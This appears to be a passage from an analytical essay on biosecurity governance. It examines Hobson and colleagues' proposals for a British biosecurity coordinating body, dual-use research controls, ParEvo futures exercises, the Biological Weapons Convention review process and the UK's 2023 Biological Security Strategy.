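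Nuclear weapons are the nearest historical test. Cremer and Kemp argue that the fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to adopt unprecedented military secrecy that did little to stop the weapons from spreading. This is good evidence that an extreme danger can concentrate power. But the American government took these steps to protect the nation, so we can't conclude from them that acting in humanity's name would be worse. It might even be better, if it made governments answer to people outside their borders.

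Hobson and Corry's essay is conceptual. It presents no new data and describes no measure that a government has adopted to secure humanity. They write of a "danger" but do not predict that it will happen, and they allow that existential security could bring necessary collective action. They also credit Sears with spelling out ideas about security that other researchers had left vague. They mention artificial intelligence only in passing, citing the British prime minister Rishi Sunak's meetings with industry leaders as a sign that politicians had begun to talk about existential risk.

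The essay offers no alternative to Sears's framework and ends with questions, such as how a world of unequal states could come to value all lives, including future ones. A health minister who accepted all its objections would know what to be wary of but have little idea how to prepare for an engineered virus.

### Security controls in the life sciences

Hobson and Corry mention scientific research as one of the things existential-risk scholars want to secure against, but they do not discuss biology in detail. Using their distinction between risks and threats to analyse laboratory research therefore goes beyond their essay.

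Fear of misuse has extended security policy far into ordinary science. According to *Biosecurity, bioterrorism and the governance of science*, an article in *Research Policy*, it now affects funding, publishing, peer review, employment, the exchange of materials, postgraduate teaching and the design of experiments. Most of the people subject to these controls have no hostile aim. A group trying to obtain a dangerous virus is a threat that ends when police arrest its members, but the risk that a published method or a trained student will one day help such a group remains as long as people study biology. The article warns that controls on dual-use technologies can also hinder their beneficial uses. Officials therefore need to decide how much lost research they will accept, because the mere possibility of misuse does not set a limit on controls.

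Some controls deal with both at once. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may catch a particular customer who is trying to assemble a pathogen, but it has to check every customer to do so. Screening is easier to justify than a general restriction on teaching because it looks for something specific and puts little burden on honest customers.

Cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological data and equipment from computer attacks, shows how a new security field can grow. Fouad (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, traces it to academic discussions in 2014 and a University of Nebraska project that the US Department of Defense funded in 2017. Eight US government agencies attended the workshop that followed. The field's development combined military funding with the language of threat, though each can occur without the other. Fouad argues that work in the field focuses on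 spectacular future attacks, such as malicious software hidden in DNA, and neglects present problems such as unequal access to biological data. If governments come to treat genetic data as a national strategic resource, researchers in poorer countries may find it harder to obtain.

The danger was real, though. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread to the drug company Merck, which the attackers had not singled out. It cost Merck an estimated $670 million and contributed to a shortage of a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hackers also targeted vaccine researchers in several countries, although Fouad finds that none of the attacks seriously damaged vaccine development. A company can guard against both kinds of attack with backups and better computer security, and neither required emergency powers.

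Even Bostrom's practical suggestions for biology are fairly modest. They include background checks for staff in some laboratories, limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. A parliament could introduce all of them by ordinary legislation and repeal any that did more harm than good. Sundaram (2023), who worked with Hobson on proposals for British biosecurity, asks whether control from above is the only way to govern dangerous science and looks at how scientists govern themselves. Scientists are often the first to see that an experiment is dangerous, but their careers depend on doing it, and their rules do not bind a secret state laboratory.

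## How would Hobson and co-authors govern dual-use research?

Hobson had already helped to write several papers of practical advice before the essay on existential security, which ends with open questions. Between 2021 and 2023, Hobson and various co-authors urged the British government to set up a central biosecurity body, teach scientists how others might misuse their work, and give people outside government a regular part in policy. All the papers are joint works, so it is impossible to tell which ideas were Hobson's.

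### The first proposals

The plan for a central body began as an argument about foreign policy. In 2021 Hobson and Brett Edwards, a security lecturer at the University of Bath, sent Parliament their *Submission of Evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee Inquiry on Tech*. They recommended "global technology assessment", a concept they admitted was contested. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it.

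Hobson and Edwards wanted Britain to monitor new science, and changes in how the world governs it, more systematically. They also thought the government needed clearer principles for its foreign policy on technology. A new institution would do this monitoring and connect Britain's experts on innovation with its diplomats. A government that did this well could influence international rules while other countries were still writing them. The Foreign Affairs Committee published its report, *Encoding values*, in July 2022, and Parliament's announcement of it led with the power of companies such as Google and Meta.

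In September 2021 Maas and colleagues, including Hobson, applied similar thinking to biology. They supported giving one body responsibility for all biological threats, partly to end a cycle of "panic and neglect" in which governments prepare for a pandemic only after suffering one. They also wanted the government to help universities, civil society and working scientists build their own capacity to assess technology.

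### A national coordinating body

Britain's first Biological Security Strategy, published in 2018, brought together the work of many departments under four aims: to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological dangers. But no single institution led the work. When the Cabinet Office asked for evidence on a new strategy, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) proposed a single lead institution.

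The new body would start with three tasks. It would develop ways to assess the security risks of research projects from beginning to end, draw universities and civil society further into policy, and expand biosecurity education. The authors suggested five parts:

- a steering committee, which would choose priorities and set up working groups;
- an administrative office, which would run the body and publish reports;
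- a strategy group of experts and other interested parties, which would develop policy options and might later check whether departments had carried them out;
- working groups on particular technologies or foreign policy questions;
- an outreach office, which would run education and work with industry and researchers.

They offered this structure as a starting point for discussion and left open where in government the body would sit. They did not propose a budget or legal powers. Without legal powers, the body could warn that an experiment was dangerous but could not stop it.

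Others had already called for something similar. In December 2020 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which consists of MPs and peers, recommended a national biosecurity centre. According to Hobson and colleagues, the recommendation focused on laboratory safety standards, disease surveillance and contributions to the government's National Security Risk Assessment. The government did not accept it. In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a centre to prevent and prepare for large-scale biological threats, whatever their origin.

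Hobson and colleagues agreed that a central organisation was needed, but wanted it to involve more outsiders and to assess new technologies continuously. They considered education and technology assessment as urgent as including biological risks in the national risk assessment. While the earlier proposals would mainly have helped the state anticipate dangers, their 2022 proposal would also have given scientists and civil society a say in what counted as dangerous.

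### Education, participation and foresight

Hobson and colleagues argue for education because they worry that many biologists do not realise how others could misuse their work. They quote a draft World Health Organization framework that calls this lack of awareness "chronic and fundamental". They admit that no large survey has confirmed it, though many smaller projects suggest it. They favour active learning over lectures, and warn that reaching the many thousands of life scientists in Britain would take far more money than anyone had yet planned to spend.

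Education works best against carelessness. A biologist who has thought about misuse might choose a safer virus for an experiment or leave a detail out of a paper.

Hobson and his co-authors define civil society broadly enough to include amateurs. They credit "DIY biologists", who work outside universities and companies and are often assumed to be a security problem, with original thinking about safe practice, and mention a biosafety manual that some of them wrote. They also want to involve the companies that make synthetic DNA, because much advanced biology now depends on them.

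Hobson and co-authors recommend assessing technology through regular "horizon scans", in which experts propose emerging issues, discuss them and score them. Their own research groups had run 26. They believe their methods substantially improve planning, but they do not report how often the scans identified something that later mattered. They also offered to review British biosecurity institutions themselves. They teach biosecurity and run these exercises for a living, so they had a professional interest in the advice. The advice may still be sound, but a government would want independent evidence before paying for it.

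### Holding the armed forces to account

Two brief recommendations relate most closely to Hobson's interest in militarisation. The authors ask officials to assess risk from the earliest stages of developing and buying new technology, "especially for safety-critical or defence-related systems". They also want accountability throughout the life of high-technology systems, "particularly those used by the military".

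Both ideas came from outside biology and appear in nearly the same words in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Shahar Avin and four CSER colleagues, including Hobson, sent to a House of Lords committee in January 2021. They based the point about accountability on a paper about autonomous weapons. Later that year Maas and colleagues asked for better risk assessment and clear lines of responsibility when the Ministry of Defence buys artificial intelligence. The 2022 submission applied the general principles to biosecurity without explaining how they would work there.

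Early assessment should transfer fairly well. Before DARPA signed contracts for Insect Allies, for instance, a reviewer could have asked how foreign governments would interpret the project. A written assessment might also help a country show that its research was defensive, which matters under a treaty where the legality of research depends on its purpose.

Lifetime accountability is harder to apply. Unlike an armed drone, a published method for altering a virus has no owner, maintenance record or date when it leaves service, and the official who paid for the work may have left the job long before anyone misuses it. The principle would still make sense for laboratories and stored pathogens, where a named person could remain responsible.

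Both recommendations also need someone to do the checking. A defence ministry assessing its own projects would probably judge them by the same vision of future war that led it to fund them. Outside experts might be more sceptical, but they would need access to secret work, and the submission does not say how they would get it.

### Exploring the future with ParEvo

Hobson's work on ParEvo, the story-writing method, gives a better idea of what wider participation might involve. Rick Davies, an evaluation consultant, designed the method to run online. In *ParEvo*, Davies, Hobson and colleagues (2023) explain that an organiser writes an opening paragraph and each participant anonymously adds what happens next. Participants then read all the additions and each choose one to continue. After several rounds the stories form a branching tree, and those that nobody continues die out. Finally, the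 participants judge which surviving stories are most and least likely, and most and least desirable.

In November 2021 Hobson and Lara Mani ran an exercise on how the world might govern risky biological research over the next four years, according to CEDIL's *The collaborative exploration of alternative futures* (2022), a webinar page from a development research programme. Hobson recruited 11 international experts, who wrote stories together, adding 80 paragraphs over eight rounds. Eleven stories survived and 20 died out. Participants made directly opposite judgements about three of the surviving stories. For two of these, some participants chose the story as the most desirable future and others chose it as the least desirable.

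Those disagreements are probably the most useful result. Specialists in the same field disagreed about which outcome they wanted as well as what would happen, so a coordinating body could not decide policy just by asking experts. The method also guards against defence planners settling on one picture of the future and no longer considering others.

The exercise's eleven participants were experts chosen by an organiser, so they do not represent the public, and in at least one round only six took part. Davies and colleagues do not present the stories as predictions. The same four authors acknowledge in a later chapter, *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (2024), that futures research is weak at evaluating its own results. This exercise surprised its participants, but it may not improve any decision they later make.

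### The 2023 workshop

Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference roughly every five years. The ninth, in late 2022, was overshadowed by Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its allegations about Ukrainian and American laboratories. In April 2023, 19 experts met in Cambridge to discuss what Britain should do next. In *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023) summarise the discussion and add their own commentary.

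The conference kept the treaty's small support unit running but could not agree on the usual review of each article. Klein and colleagues partly blame the rule that every state must consent. They describe two ways diplomats avoid settling a dispute. In "consensus by deletion", they remove the disputed passage from the final document, which may therefore not record the most important disagreements. In "consensus by deferral", they pass the dispute to a later meeting, which then has more to settle than it can manage. The conference's main achievement was a new working group with seven topics, including verification, scientific review and finance. Klein and colleagues doubted that it could succeed where the conference had failed.

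They also write that most life scientists do not see the treaty as relevant to them, and that universities seldom reward this kind of policy work. Some scientists may stay away because taking part could look like an admission that their research is "risky". The report has no survey showing how common this fear is. If it is widespread, voluntary assessment will miss some of the people who are most important to reach. Assessing every project would remove the stigma, but would take time from many researchers whose work poses little danger.

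Participants said policymakers valued informal conversations with outside experts. Klein and colleagues point out that only people who already have some access can hold such conversations. Official documents often give no contact details, so even inviting an official to a workshop can depend on knowing one. Klein and colleagues warn that a small group of "usual suspects" may end up shaping policy. Their own event brought together academics, campaigners and officials, so its organisers had some of this access.

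Several participants doubted that civil servants and diplomats could keep up with new technology. Participants also criticised the 2018 strategy for having no coordinating body and no detailed plan for carrying out or funding its aims. This is only weak support for the 2022 proposal, because Hobson, Sundaram and Edwards were among the 19 participants. The group did not settle whether a national strategy should contain detailed instructions or broad commitments that departments pursue in their own way.

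### What the British government did

The UK government published a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. Two years later, it had a lead minister for biosecurity and a dedicated coordination unit in the Cabinet Office, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). It had also set up a Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, with members from industry, universities and think tanks. The panel meets quarterly and helps look for emerging risks. On its recommendation, the government issued voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which it may later make compulsory.

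These changes address the complaint that nobody was in charge, and the panel resembles part of what Hobson and colleagues wanted. It is impossible to tell whether their submission made any difference, because the parliamentary committee and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had already asked for a central body, and the pandemic had given ministers a strong reason to act.

The government's version is also narrower. A Cabinet Office unit coordinates departments, while Hobson and colleagues wanted a body in which outsiders would help oversee policy. The strategy's 15 intended outcomes include a public information campaign, but none is specifically about training scientists, and none covers the risks of Britain's own defence research. The Ministry of Defence leads the work on microbial forensics, which traces where a germ came from, and funds biosecurity projects abroad. These roles protect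 the country from biological threats posed by others, whereas in 2022 Hobson and colleagues also wanted scrutiny of Britain's own military technology.

### The treaty four years later

Klein and colleagues' doubts about the working group have proved justified so far. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group in a video message that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The UK Government had listed the scientific body and the cooperation mechanism among its aims in July 2025.

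In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and military equipment, and risks that artificial intelligence makes possible. A treaty that ignored crops would leave an obvious gap, but adding subjects for a group that has to agree on everything could worsen the overload that Klein and colleagues described.

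Better scientific advice alone is unlikely to break the deadlock. A state that dislikes inspections can block them even if it understands the technology well, and the war in Ukraine has made compromise harder. Klein and colleagues suggest that independent experts could review new science outside the treaty and pass on their findings informally. This would prevent any state from vetoing the review, but states could still ignore the findings.

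### Can a critic of security work through a security strategy?

Hobson and Corry published their warning about security thinking three months after the new British strategy came out. In the 2022 submission, Hobson and ten co-authors had instead asked the government to make better use of such a strategy. Hobson's views may have changed in between, and his co-authors also had to accept the submission's wording, so the two texts need not agree fully.

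There is a good case that Hobson's broader view of biological security conflicts with his worry about dividing the world into "us" and "them". He and his colleagues wanted biological security to include climate change and environmental damage, which would treat more of ordinary life as a security matter. This can lead to the kind of division that worried Hobson and Corry. In the foreword to the government's 2025 report, the minister Pat McFadden comes very close to it when he warns of actors "hostile to our values and way of life". The government also wants to encourage other countries to take a "national security approach" to biological threats. Klein and colleagues themselves note that diplomats had often kept public health apart from weapons control because they did not want it treated as a security issue. A country may hesitate to share virus samples if it thinks a foreign security agency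 will be the first to study them.

However, the submission proposes no emergency powers. It recommends committees, courses and regular assessment, all of which a later government could change or abolish. This is much closer to what Corry called the politics of risk than to a state of emergency. Including more people would also open biosecurity to more debate, and the recommendations on defence would subject the armed forces to scrutiny. Britain was going to have a strategy whether or not critics of security contributed, and if they had stayed away, people with fewer doubts would have written it.

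The second case better defends what Hobson and colleagues asked for, but the first better describes the risk they took, because the government could adopt the coordination without the shared oversight. Advisers in that position may improve a security strategy without changing who can hold the government to account for it. Their influence would be more credible if an outside panel could examine the Ministry of Defence's own biological research and publish its findings.
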